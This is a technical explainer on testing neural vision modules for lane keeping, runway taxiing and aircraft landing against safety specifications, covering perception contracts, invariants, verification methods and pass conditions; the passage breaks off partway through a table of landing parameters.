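# Testing a learned vision module against its specification with field and synthetic images

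## The vision module, its specification and the missing definition of images

A vision module is the part of an automated system that turns a camera image into an estimate of something in the world, such as how far a car has drifted from the middle of its lane. Its core is now almost always a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to example images rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Ordinary code usually surrounds the network, for instance to draw a complete line through the scattered pixels it has marked as lane paint. Driver-assistance systems, aircraft that land by camera and farm robots that steer between rows of maize all depend on such modules. The modules make mistakes, some of which can take a vehicle off the road.

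Engineers normally judge a safety-critical program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. When the stakes are high enough, they try to prove mathematically that the program meets it. For a vision module, they can state exactly which estimates are acceptable in a given state of the world, but nobody has managed to define exactly which images belong to that state. A proof requires a description of the program's inputs, so engineers have to test the module instead, using field images (recorded by a real camera in the place of use) and synthetic images (rendered, altered or generated by a computer).

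### A car that keeps to its lane

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) analyses a lane-keeping system for a small electric car. The car's actual control code runs on a simulated vehicle, in a lane 4.0 m wide, at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. The car counts as safe while it stays within 2.0 m (half the lane width) of the centre line.

The same cycle repeats twenty times a second. The world is in some state, which includes the car's position and heading, whether the road is wet or dry, and where the sun is. The camera turns this state into an image. The vision module turns the image into two numbers, the car's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the lane. A controller, here little more than a one-line formula, turns the two numbers into a steering angle. The car then moves, which puts the world in a new state.

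Those two numbers are the only information the controller receives about the road, so an error in them directly affects the steering. Suppose the car is 0.9 m left of centre, parallel to the lane, and moving at 2.8 m/s. With a correct estimate, the formula gives about 8 degrees of steering to the right, towards the centre. If the module instead outputs 0.3 m right of centre, the formula gives almost 3 degrees to the left, and the car moves further out.

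The ground truth is the actual value of the quantity the module estimates. A perception contract is a formal condition on pairs of ground truth and estimate under which the whole system stays safe. The simplest condition is a tolerance ("within 20 cm of the truth"), but a contract can take any form that keeps the system safe. Astorga and colleagues used a search program to find one for a car between 0.6 and 1.2 m left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. Let y and θ be the true distance (in metres) and heading (in radians), and d and ψ the module's estimates, which have the opposite sign by the paper's convention. If y + θ + d + ψ is at least 0.163, then y + θ − ψ must be at least 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ must be below 0.415. Otherwise, θ + ψ must be below 0.132.

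If the car is at 0.9 m with a heading of −0.13, about 7 degrees towards the centre, a perfect module outputs −0.9 and 0.13. The four numbers cancel, and the estimate passes. A distance output of −0.6, which places the car 30 cm too near the centre, fails. An output of −1.2, wrong by 30 cm in the other direction, passes because it only makes the car steer harder towards the middle. The formula is hardly intuitive, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could easily write such contracts, but it is formal in that arithmetic on four numbers determines whether an estimate passes.

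Now take the sentence "this image shows a car 0.9 m left of centre". An image, to a computer, is a grid of brightness values. To make the sentence formal one would need a rule that takes any such grid and settles, again by calculation, whether the sentence is true of it. The difficulty shows up as soon as one writes out the full requirement on the module:

for every state s that the car can reach, Contract(truth(s), Module(Camera(s))) holds.

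The contract is a formula, and the module is a program whose owner has all its parameters. The camera, together with the light and the road in front of it, is a physical process. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states that such a sensor has no closed-form description. Without one, a prover has no mathematical expression for the images that the module receives.

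### Why nobody can write the definition

One explanation for the missing definition is the variety of images. The same position in the same lane yields a different image at noon and at dusk, on fresh asphalt and on patched asphalt, through a clean lens and through a smeared one. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, work with runway images of only 8 by 16 grey pixels, yet at 256 grey levels even that format allows about 10^308 different grids. Size alone does not rule out a definition, since even an infinite set can have a simple one, as the even numbers do. But a definition of images would need a compact rule that covers every cause that can alter a pixel and every combination of those causes. After one fatal crash of a partly automated car, the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish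 a white truck from a bright sky, though neither the truck nor the sky was unusual. The causes might be few enough to model in a factory hall with fixed lamps and a swept floor, but they are not on a public road. The argument from variety is therefore a practical one, and its strength depends on where the system has to work.

Another explanation is that concepts such as "pedestrian" have no exact definition. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) splits the requirement that a self-driving car must not run over pedestrians into two claims, that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all those it has detected. A formal proof of the detection claim would have to start from the set of all images that contain pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, but the paper points out that no exact characterisation exists of what a pedestrian is or looks like. A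 definition would have to include or exclude cases such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle, legs visible under a parked van and a life-size figure on a poster.

This problem is less severe for the lane-keeping car, because a surveyor can measure its distance from the centre line without deciding what pixels mean. The concept of a lane does become vague where the paint has worn away or roadworks have left two sets of lines. Still, vague concepts affect modules that sort things into categories much more than modules that estimate a distance or an angle.

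Some images also have no single right answer. In thick fog, the camera may produce the same white image whether the car is 0.9 m left or 0.9 m right of centre. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that a simulator need not produce a different image for every state, as long as the specification requires only an estimate within some tolerance. This is true only if the states that share an image are close enough together. The module has to give the same output for both, and one output can be within 20 cm of both true values only if those values are at most 40 cm apart. The two positions in the fog example are 1.8 m apart, so no module can comply, however well it is trained. A specification has to deal with such images another way, either by excluding fog from the operating domain (the stated range of places, positions, light and weather in which the system may be used) or by allowing the module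 to report that it has no estimate.

The most interesting argument is that the definition would be circular. A program that could take any image and return the car's distance from the centre line without error would itself be a perfect vision module. There would be no reason to check the car's module against it, since one could install the program instead. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that anyone who could extract this information without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

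A specification for a sorting program requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, and checking this is far easier than sorting. Most formal verification relies on that difference. No comparable shortcut is known for images. A checker could be larger and slower than the module in the car, and so probably more accurate, but showing that it was accurate would require exactly the same kind of evidence. This circularity can be avoided for individual images, because the ground truth need not come from the image. A position sensor on the car, or a tape measure, can give the true distance at the moment the camera takes a particular image, but it can't provide a rule that covers images nobody has taken.

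The three arguments differ in strength. The circularity argument applies to every vision module, the variety argument to any module that works outdoors, and the vagueness argument mainly to modules that name objects. Together, they imply that the engineer has no general definition of the images but does have individual images with known ground truth, which can be used to test the module.

### Proving one half and testing the other

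Astorga and colleagues therefore split the safety argument into two tasks. The first is to prove that the system stays safe if the module meets its contract. This task does not involve images, because the contract mentions only ground truth and estimate, and existing tools for verifying control systems can handle it. The second is to find out whether the module meets the contract. They write that nobody can prove this, because no formal specification links images to ground truth. They instead propose extensive testing with field images and with synthetic images aimed at borderline and rare events.

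A theorem in the paper connects the two halves. It starts from an invariant, a condition on the system's state that, once true, stays true at every step and implies safety. For the lane-keeping car, the invariant is roughly that the car never gets further from being centred and aligned, except by small amounts when it is already close. The theorem assumes that the invariant holds when the controller receives perfect information, that every estimate the contract allows also preserves the invariant, and that the mathematical model covers everything the real car and road can do. Under these assumptions, the car is safe if the module's estimate satisfies the contract in every state the car can reach. The proof goes step by step. The invariant holds at the start, and each estimate that satisfies the contract leads to a steering command that keeps the invariant true at the next step.

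The premise has to hold for "every state that the car can reach", but a test examines only some of those states under some conditions. A single bad estimate can refute the premise, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although the car will not necessarily crash. No number of good estimates makes the premise certain. The proof also relies on the model of the car allowing for every real skid, which is another claim about the physical world that somebody has to check by measurement. That claim is much easier to check, because a model can permit a wide range of skidding without describing how wet the road is. No one has found a similarly broad description of images.

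The split also means that retraining the module requires new tests but no new proof, because a contract that preserves the invariant does so whichever network produces the estimates. CAMUS, by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, separates perception from reasoning for a related purpose. A manufacturer facing different traffic rules in different countries would verify perception once and repeat the verification only for the reasoning. Both schemes need an estimate that an outsider can inspect. Many recent systems train a single network to go from pixels to steering without producing such an estimate, and CAMUS concedes that this end-to-end design can be much more efficient in general. Those systems have no estimate for a contract to describe, so neither scheme can be applied to them.

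The missing definition of images also causes a problem in testing, though a milder one. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for a test case, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. For a payroll program, the tax rules are an oracle. For the lane-keeping car, the contract is only a partial oracle, because it determines whether an estimate is acceptable for a given ground truth but does not supply the ground truth. That has to come from instruments during recording, from a simulator whose operator placed the car at 0.9 m before rendering the image, or from a person who judges the picture by eye. Each source has drawbacks. Astorga and colleagues note that instruments confine the tests to specially equipped settings, and a person looking at a photograph will not reliably tell 0.9 m from 0.8 m.

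Some partial oracles require less effort. A tester can run a second, independently built vision module and look for disagreement, although two networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same ones. A tester can also use a known relation between images. For example, mirroring a picture of a symmetrical road from left to right should change the sign of the estimated distance. This test needs no ground truth, and a violation reveals a real fault. But a module that outputs zero for every image also passes, so such a relation can only supplement known ground truth.

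### What existing proofs about neural networks cover

Researchers have been proving theorems about neural networks for years, including some networks that process images, and the theorems are sound. But a theorem needs a formal set of inputs, so each of these proofs replaces the camera with a substitute, and the guarantee covers only the images that the substitute can produce.

The largest body of work concerns local robustness, and it uses stored images plus small changes in place of a definition of images. A classifier is locally robust at an image x₀, with margin ε, if it gives the same answer for x₀ + δ as for x₀ whenever the size of the change δ is at most ε. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. In a 2020 review of the field, Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite provable robustness for 97% of images of handwritten digits at a margin of 0.1 (on a brightness scale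 from 0 to 1), and for 50% of small colour photographs at a margin of 0.006, which is about one and a half steps on the usual scale of 256. The tools have improved a great deal since, and verifiers of this family are now used inside proofs about whole control loops, but they still cover only tiny neighbourhoods around existing images. Even within a neighbourhood, the proof shows only that the answer is constant, and whether that answer is correct for x₀ depends on a label that comes from outside the proof.

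A global version of the property would require the network to give the same answer for any two images that differ by at most ε. CAMUS sets this version aside as intractable. It would also be undesirable over the set of all possible pixel grids, because a chain of small changes connects any image to any other, so the network would have to give every image the same answer. To be useful, the property would have to apply only to meaningful images, which again requires the missing definition.

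Small pixel changes also do not represent how images change as a vehicle moves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, observe that a slight turn of the camera can alter every pixel, so a per-pixel margin wide enough to include the turn would include almost any other image too. They instead divide the scene into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and give each object a known motion as a function of the state. For example, an arm at angle θ is the picture of the arm rotated by θ. For a range of states, such as 40 to 45 degrees, they calculate upper and lower bounds on each pixel of each object and blend these into bounds on the whole image. They then pass the image bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to bound where the system can be at the next step.

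The method yields true outer bounds without using a learned approximation of the camera. Estornell and colleagues demonstrate it on three standard control exercises (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum, swinging a two-part arm) with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, where bounding the image takes between 4 and 26 seconds. The bounds loosen as the steps accumulate, and for the two-part arm they loosen faster at the highest resolution. The images are flat drawings in which only the parts move. For the lane-keeping car, this kind of proof could cover the shift of two painted lines as the car drifts sideways, but it would not cover a bridge's shadow across them unless somebody added the shadow as another object with a known law of motion. Estornell and colleagues say that scenes must divide into separate objects and that real-world use would need further guarantees about the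 gap between simulation and reality.

CAMUS proposes a richer substitute, a simulator. This is a function g that takes a list of settings s (the road, the weather, the number of pedestrians and their positions) and returns an image. Since the settings specify the pedestrians explicitly, one can write a formal requirement: for every s, the module's output on the image g(s) must agree with s, at least in the settings that matter and within a tolerance. "Pedestrian" is then defined as whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one. CAMUS accepts the resulting limitation: the theorem is about the simulator's pedestrians, and it applies to the street only to the extent that the simulator is realistic and its scenes are varied enough.

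The proof of concept was very small. Girard-Satabin and colleagues drew black-and-white images with one-pixel obstacles and trained a network to raise an alert whenever an obstacle lay in the lower half. They then used general-purpose logic solvers to try to prove that the network would never miss such an obstacle. The best solver needed 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5, and 434 seconds for 7 by 7, where the other three solvers exceeded the one-hour limit. By the paper's count, there are 19,650 possible images at the largest size, few enough to run through the network one at a time. A driving simulator may have thousands or even millions of settings, and the researchers left expressing such a program in logic for later work.

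One way round that problem is to train a small neural network to imitate the simulator and to verify the imitation. Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera on its wing. They explain that specifying the input directly would have required them to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and trained a generator, a network that produces a plausible image for any given position and heading. Two further inputs account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then connected the generator's output to the vision module's input, forming a single network that takes four numbers and produces an estimate, with the pixels as internal values.

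They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the most extreme steering commands possible in each, and traced where the aircraft could go. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of possible states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line and remains there. The analysis could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway from some starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards.

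The result is mathematically strong because it covers every combination of the four inputs, not just a sample, but it required concessions in the images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) report in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that Katz and colleagues reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16 to keep the verification tractable. This cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. Katz and colleagues also found that the generator often produced artefacts near the limits of its two extra inputs, so they narrowed the permitted range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible, and it shows how much the theorem depends on what was in effect their choice of which images to count. To measure what the generator leaves out, they calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. But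 the training images come from the same simulator and the same 200-metre stretch of one runway. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

Five years later, the approach has advanced a good deal. In the current benchmark, emergency braking, a module estimates the distance to an obstacle from simulated frames of 32 by 32 pixels, and the verifier checks 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed.

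| Substitute for the camera | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The unsafe cells are little help in judging the vision module. Under the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 m/s², and by a rough calculation the car cannot stop in time from about 31% of the starting states, whatever the module outputs. The progress is in the undecided column. Like the older generators, the world model in the last row is a small network that produces images, but its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, whereas theirs had no physical meaning. A guarantee made with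 the world model therefore comes with a stated range of conditions.

The table also leaves out a trade-off between the completeness of the proof and how closely the generated images resemble the simulator's. The complete proof is for the greyscale generator, which scores 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, against simulator frames not used in its training. The colour world model scores 0.823. There is a similar trade-off between the vision module's accuracy and how much can be proved. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original module with a simpler one, whose average error is 0.38 m against 0.17 m for the original. In about ten GPU-hours, their procedure could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler module but only 10 with the original.

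Faster computers and better algorithms will probably continue to reduce the number of undecided cases, and the method is not inherently limited to small images. But these advances do not establish how well the substitute matches the camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and evaluated their world models only on simulated frames, and they say that no formal guarantee relates the substitute to the camera it replaces. Finding out how closely the two agree requires images from a real camera, each with a measured ground truth.

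## Setting the pass condition from what the whole system can tolerate

A field image with a measured ground truth becomes a test case only once someone decides which estimates pass. Computer vision researchers usually score a module by its average accuracy over a large set of images. This score is useful for ranking modules, but there is no score at which a car becomes safe.

A vehicle detector is a module that draws a box around each vehicle in an image. Testers commonly compare its box with the correct one by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL* (Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) shows two misplaced boxes that both score about one third. A car that must stop for vehicles in its way would stop with one box but drive on with the other. The pass threshold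 is also arbitrary and unrelated to braking, yet the pass rate depends on it. On 2,736 vehicles in field images from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings, the paper's detector passed 79.7% of the time at a threshold of 0.6 and 52.3% at 0.8.

Tanaka and colleagues then passed a detection if it led to the same decision as the correct box. Under their rule, the car must stop if a vehicle's box reaches into a fixed band along the bottom of the image. The overall pass rate was 92.4%. But only 569 of the vehicles required a stop, and the published counts show that the detector failed on 131 of those, or 23%. It failed on less than 4% of the vehicles that the car could ignore, and there were almost four times as many of these, so they largely determined the overall pass rate. The detector was a version of YOLOv3, from 2018. A current one would surely miss fewer cars, but its overall pass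 rate could mislead in the same way.

An average error in centimetres has a similar defect for the lane-keeping car. It leaves out the direction of the errors, so two modules that both average 20 cm can give very different rides.

The pass condition has to come from the system around the module, but researchers derive it that way less often than one might expect. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of papers on computer-controlled physical systems, finds that safety guarantees often lack explicit assumptions about perception. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for learned components does not cover how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), however, cites earlier work that turns such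 objectives into accuracy requirements. Perception contracts are the most developed way to derive a pass condition for a system with a known controller.

### What the lane-keeping car can tolerate

Astorga and colleagues begin without a vision module. They suppose that the controller receives the exact offset and heading, and they take an invariant that proves the car safe under that assumption. As before, y and θ are the true offset (positive to the left) and heading (negative when the nose points right), and perfect estimates are d = −y and ψ = −θ. A single number expresses how far the car is from being centred and aligned:

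V = √(y² + θ²)

In its strict form, the invariant is that V never increases from one step to the next. V adds metres to radians, which has no physical meaning, but it is zero only when the car is exactly where it should be. If V starts below 2 and never increases, the car cannot get 2 m from the centre.

The next step is to find the estimates that still preserve this invariant. An estimate affects V only through the steering angle δ. With the paper's constants and a speed of 2.8 m/s, one step of a twentieth of a second works like this:

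δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / 2.8), limited to ±0.61

next y = y + 0.14 sin(θ + δ)

next θ = θ + 0.08 sin(δ)

Suppose the car is 0.9 m left of centre and points about 7 degrees towards it, so that y = 0.9, θ = −0.12 and V = 0.908. Perfect estimates (d = −0.9, ψ = 0.12) give a slight turn to the right, and V falls to 0.888. If the heading estimate stays correct and only the distance estimate changes, V still falls slightly at d = 0.05, which places the car 5 cm right of centre, but rises at d = 0.06. Even an estimate of 5 m left of centre lowers V. In this state, the system therefore tolerates a distance error of up to 95 cm to the right and any error to the left.

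A uniform tolerance of 20 cm would reject many harmless estimates here and accept harmful ones elsewhere. If the car is 10 cm left of centre and parallel to the lane, a 20 cm error can put the estimated position 10 cm right of centre, and the controller then steers the car further left.

That second case also shows where the strict invariant becomes impractical. When the car is perfectly centred and aligned, V is zero, and any steering at all increases it. Even an excellent module will sometimes mistake 1 cm left for 1 cm right, which endangers nobody. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, met the same problem in earlier work on this vehicle. They explain that feedback of limited resolution can bring a system into the neighbourhood of its target but cannot hold it exactly there. Astorga and colleagues therefore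 relax the invariant:

next V ≤ max(V, ρ)

The car may drift while V is below the threshold ρ, which is set to 1.0, but V must not increase when it is above ρ. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre and at most 15 degrees out of line, so V starts at no more than 1.23 and never exceeds that value. This leaves a wide margin to the 2 m limit.

Under the relaxed invariant, an image from the middle of the lane cannot fail the test. The speed and the steering limit keep V from changing by more than 0.15 in one step, so wherever V is below 0.85, no estimate can break the relaxed invariant, even if the module outputs random numbers. That applies to about 70% of the range of positions and headings in the study. The safety argument still holds, because the module's estimates begin to matter once the car has drifted further out. But a tester who wants informative cases has to place the car further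 out or choose a smaller ρ.

### The theorem and its assumptions

A perception contract accepts some or all of the tolerable pairs of ground truth and estimate, and no others. In full, the safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues has four assumptions:

1. The mathematical model can imitate the real car and road. Every real starting state has a counterpart in the model with the same offset and heading, and whatever the real car does in response to a steering command, the model can do too, ending in a counterpart of the new state.
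2. The invariant holds whenever the controller runs with this model under perfect perception, and it implies safety.
3. In every state that satisfies the invariant, any estimate that the contract accepts for that ground truth leads to a command that keeps the invariant true.
4. In every state that the real system can reach, the camera and the module together produce an estimate that the contract accepts.

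If all four hold, the real car with its real camera and module is safe. Image tests address only the fourth. The framework treats time as a series of steps and assumes each estimate comes from a single image. Astorga and colleagues do not cover modules that combine several frames, which they leave to future work.

The third assumption covers every state with the given offset and heading, whatever the car's speed or the road's grip, so it is stricter than checking that the car is currently safe. In one simulated case, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but the module detected only two. The resulting command preserved the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. The contract rejected the estimate, whereas a monitor that checked only the slow car would have detected no problem.

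*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses "conformance" to mean the module's adherence to its contract. It defines conformance as all or nothing, as the theorem requires. A test can measure only the proportion of cases, under a stated distribution, in which the estimate satisfies the contract.

Miao and colleagues simulated a car following another in 54 scenarios that combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two older vision modules, a lane finder from 2018 and a small vehicle detector from 2023, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and only the clear-weather scenarios were safe. Miao and colleagues then trained a network to list the true states that might lie behind each estimate, and had the controller act on the riskiest one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios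 safe and increased driving time by 2.8% on average. On data outside the network's training set, the list contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That level of conformance did not prevent failures in the other 12 scenarios, and in their logs the researchers found states that the list had missed.

### How the search finds a contract

The ideal contract would accept every tolerable pair, but that set depends on all the states the car might be in and on trigonometric functions, so it may have no formula in any manageable logic. Astorga and colleagues settle for a subset they can express with comparisons such as "this sum of variables is below this constant", joined by "and", "or" and "if". They divide the range of offsets and headings into regions and search for one contract in each.

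The researchers first run the module on images with known ground truth. An optimisation solver labels each pair of ground truth and estimate positive if the estimate preserves the invariant and negative if it might not. A program called the learner then builds a decision tree, a flowchart of comparisons, that separates the positive and negative pairs with no errors. A second program, the checker, searches for a counterexample, a pair that the tree accepts although it can break the invariant. If the checker finds one, the learner adds it to the negative examples and builds a new tree, and if none exists, the tree becomes the contract.

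For the car at constant speed, with all four variables available and the relaxed invariant, this took an average of 97 seconds and about eight rounds per safe region (one where every training image had preserved the invariant). The slowest region took 79 rounds. Under the strict invariant, the average was about 31 rounds and 17 minutes.

The proof has a small gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and rounds its numbers, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the tree already excludes. A second solver filters these out. When only such false counterexamples remain, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract, though they concede that they have not technically proved it safe in these cases. Anyone who relied on such a contract for a real vehicle would need a stronger checker to complete the proof.

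The final formula depends on the module as well as the car, because its constants lie between the outputs this module produced and the counterexamples the checker found. After retraining, the old contract may be needlessly strict for the new module's errors, so a new search may be worthwhile.

### One contract worked by hand

Here again is the published contract for offsets of 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left and headings of about 6 to 9 degrees towards the centre:

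If y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, the pass condition requires y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415.

Otherwise, require θ + ψ < 0.132.

The sum y + θ + d + ψ is easier to read as (y + d) + (θ + ψ), the distance error plus the heading error. It is positive when the combined errors weaken the steering towards the centre. The contract allows a small or negative sum if the heading error is below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). It allows a larger sum only under an extra condition, which depends mostly on how far the car is from the centre.

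Take θ = −0.12 and a correct heading estimate, ψ = 0.12.

| True offset y | Estimate d | Distance error | y + θ + d + ψ | y + θ − ψ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | −0.70 m | 20 cm | 0.20 | 0.66 | fails |
| 1.15 m | −0.90 m | 25 cm | 0.25 | 0.91 | passes |

Both totals exceed 0.163, so the extra condition applies. The first pair fails because 0.66 is below 0.859. The second passes, even though its error is larger and the car is nearer the edge of the lane. Astorga and colleagues write that a lane-keeping invariant allows more error in the middle of the lane than at the edge, so one would generally expect the opposite result.

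By the steering equations, the estimate that fails the contract lowers V from 0.908 to 0.892, so the car moves closer to its ideal state and even the strict invariant holds. The relaxed invariant could not have been violated at this offset, because even full steering in the wrong direction would raise V only to 0.969. The contract rejects a pair that the system tolerates, most likely because the learner's flowchart needs cutoffs and this pair fell on the wrong side of one.

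An estimate can therefore fail the contract without putting the car in danger. The contract accepts only some of the tolerable pairs, and even an estimate that breaks the invariant may leave the car far from the lane edge. When a test image fails, the sensible next step is to run the estimate through the steering equations and check whether V rises above what the invariant allows. If it does, the module has a fault that matters to the proof; otherwise, the contract is too narrow.

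### What the experiments measured

The lane study used 24,144 images from a simulator. They covered offsets up to 1.2 m, headings up to 15 degrees, roads with two, four and six lanes, and both day and dawn light. The researchers split the images into 40 regions. A second study used 7,733 simulated images for a farm robot that drives at 0.2 m/s between crop rows 0.76 m apart.

To test the contracts on new images, they simulated another 800 runs of the car, each 20 seconds long, and 400 of the robot, each 10 seconds long. For every image, they compared the contract's result with the solver's result on whether the estimate preserved the invariant. In the table, a region is "unsafe" if the estimate from at least one training image failed to preserve the invariant. The contract counts are for a constant speed of 2.8 m/s.

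| Invariant | Variables in the contract | Contracts found, safe regions | Contracts found, unsafe regions | Correctly classified, safe regions | Correctly classified, unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | two errors only | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Strict | all four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| Relaxed | two errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 99.9% | 79.6% |
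| Relaxed | all four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 99.9% | 88.6% |

The paper's text gives contracts for all 30 safe regions in the last row, but its results table gives 26. A later comparison gives 33 contracts over all 40 regions, which agrees with 26 plus 7. The search with all four variables succeeded in all 40 regions when the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, and it succeeded in all 25 for the farm robot.

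The 99.9% is limited evidence of the contract's accuracy. The published region is 0.6 m wide and about 3 degrees high. If all 40 regions are that size, half of them lie within 0.6 m of the centre, where no estimate can break the relaxed invariant, so a contract that accepted everything would score 100% there. The figures for the unsafe regions are more informative. A contract that has passed the checker should not accept a pair that breaks the invariant, so nearly all of its mistakes should be rejections of tolerable estimates. In the last row, that would be about one image in nine.

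These percentages measure how well a formula agrees with a solver about which estimates are tolerable, not how often the module passes. All the test images came from the simulator that supplied the training images, and none showed rain, glare or worn paint. The experiments support the claim that a computer can find usable contracts for realistic controllers, but they did not test whether LaneNet, the 2018 network inside the car's module, satisfies those contracts on a real road.

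### Other ways to set the pass condition

The perception contract developed directly from the error bound of Hsieh and colleagues. For each region, they fit a straight-line relation between the ground truth and the module's outputs, which captures any systematic bias. They then draw a circle around the output that the line predicts, using a solver to find the largest circle that contains no estimate that breaks the invariant. The module passes if its output falls inside the circle. An auditor can read this condition at a glance, and Hsieh and colleagues also inserted it into the controller's C code and checked the whole program with a standard verification tool.

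A circle fits one-sided tolerances poorly. For the car at y = 0.9 and θ = −0.12, a circle around the perfect estimate can have a radius of only about 0.15 under the strict invariant, because a heading error of 0.15 radians is enough to raise V. That radius also limits the distance error to 15 cm, although the car could tolerate 95 cm. Astorga and colleagues found that circles took about 5 seconds per region, while contracts took more than 90. On average, the circles contained 95% of the tolerable training pairs in safe regions but only 51% in unsafe regions, and they contained none in the worst region.

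Smaller regions help because the worst state in a region sets the radius for the whole region. With 160 regions, several had more than 90% of outputs inside the circle. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as probabilities of safety, because they sampled positions uniformly and real vehicles are not spread uniformly over positions. Error bounds suit a first survey of where a module is weak, and modules whose errors are small and similar in all directions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still uses bounded error as its example of a guarantee that a perception component can give the rest of a system.

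Both methods need a controller and equations of motion. A pedestrian detector that a supplier sells to several carmakers has neither when it is tested. For such modules, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose human vision as the standard. A requirement has three parts: a precisely defined change to the image, a range for its strength, and a statement of which outputs must stay the same and which must change with the image. For example, if the image shifts to the left, the box around the pedestrian must shift too, but the label "pedestrian" must stay the same. The range ends where the change would start to make a difference to a person, a point estimated with a mathematical model of human vision.

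In the paper's example, the change is random noise. According to the model of vision, noise in one street scene was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had previously missed. Both count as violations, although the second is an improvement, because the requirement compares the module's output on the noisy image with its output on the original, not with the ground truth. The 0.067 limit also looks doubtful. The paper does not state its brightness scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means typical deviations of about a quarter of the full range, which most people would notice at once. A tester should confirm such limits with real viewers. Human-based requirements are a reasonable minimum for modules that recognise objects, particularly where nobody can define the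 object. Meeting them does not establish that the module's original answer was right or that the vehicle is safe.

The stopping rule that Tanaka and colleagues applied to the KITTI images is written in BBSL, a formal language for rules about the positions of boxes. Each rule treats a box as a horizontal and a vertical interval and specifies a reaction for each arrangement, such as "stop if the vehicle's vertical interval overlaps the stopping zone". At an overlap threshold of 0.6, the ordinary score and the rule gave different results for 411 of the 2,736 vehicles. In 379 of these cases, the box failed the threshold but the decision was correct, often because part of the vehicle was out of view. In 28 of the remaining 32, the box met the threshold but the car would have failed to stop.

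Rules of this kind suit detectors whose output feeds a simple decision, and they work on any existing collection of field images with labelled boxes. Tanaka and colleagues applied them to one vehicle at a time, and the language cannot yet express conditions that span several frames. The main weakness is the stopping zone, which was a fixed band of pixels unrelated to speed or braking distance. The rule is as formal as a perception contract, but nobody has shown that a car that meets the rule stays safe. An engineer could close that gap by calculating the zone from a braking invariant, just as the lane-keeping contract is derived from a steering invariant.

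## Dividing the operating conditions and measuring coverage

The safety theorem requires the vision module to meet its contract in every state the system can reach, in any light and weather it may be used in. Nobody can test all of that, so a tester draws up a list of conditions and measures coverage, which is the share of those conditions that the tests have exercised. Coverage depends on how the tester draws up the list as well as on the tests.

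### An aircraft's landing cone

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines such a set for a camera system that helps civil aircraft land. ODD stands for operational design domain, the industry's term for the operating domain. Six numbers describe the positions and orientations the aircraft may have, measured from the aiming point, where the aircraft should touch down, 300 m past the start of the runway.

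| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 m to 5.6 km) | distance to the aiming point along the centre line |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | height of the aircraft, as an angle at the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | sideways position, as an angle at the aiming point |
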